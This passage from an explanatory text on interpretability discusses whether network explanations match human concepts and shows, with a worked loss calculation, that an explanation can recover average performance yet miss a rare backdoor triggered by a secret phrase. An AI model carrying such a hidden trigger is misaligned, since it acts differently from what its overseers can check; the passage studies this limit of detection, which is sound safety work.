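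Gauderis and colleagues prove that simplifying a model's structure also shortens the explanation for a human reader, under a condition on how well the model's components match human concepts. That condition raises Byrnes's question about labels again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the match as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. They argue that reverse-engineering networks can't succeed unless this is true. The conjecture doesn't cover memorised facts, but those are easier to read once someone has labelled them.

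An explanation can recover nearly all of a model's average performance and still omit a rare behaviour that readers most need to know about. Suppose a model contains a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret phrase, which affects one token in a billion. If an explanation omits the backdoor and is wrong by 20 nats on that token, the average loss rises by 0.00000002 nats.
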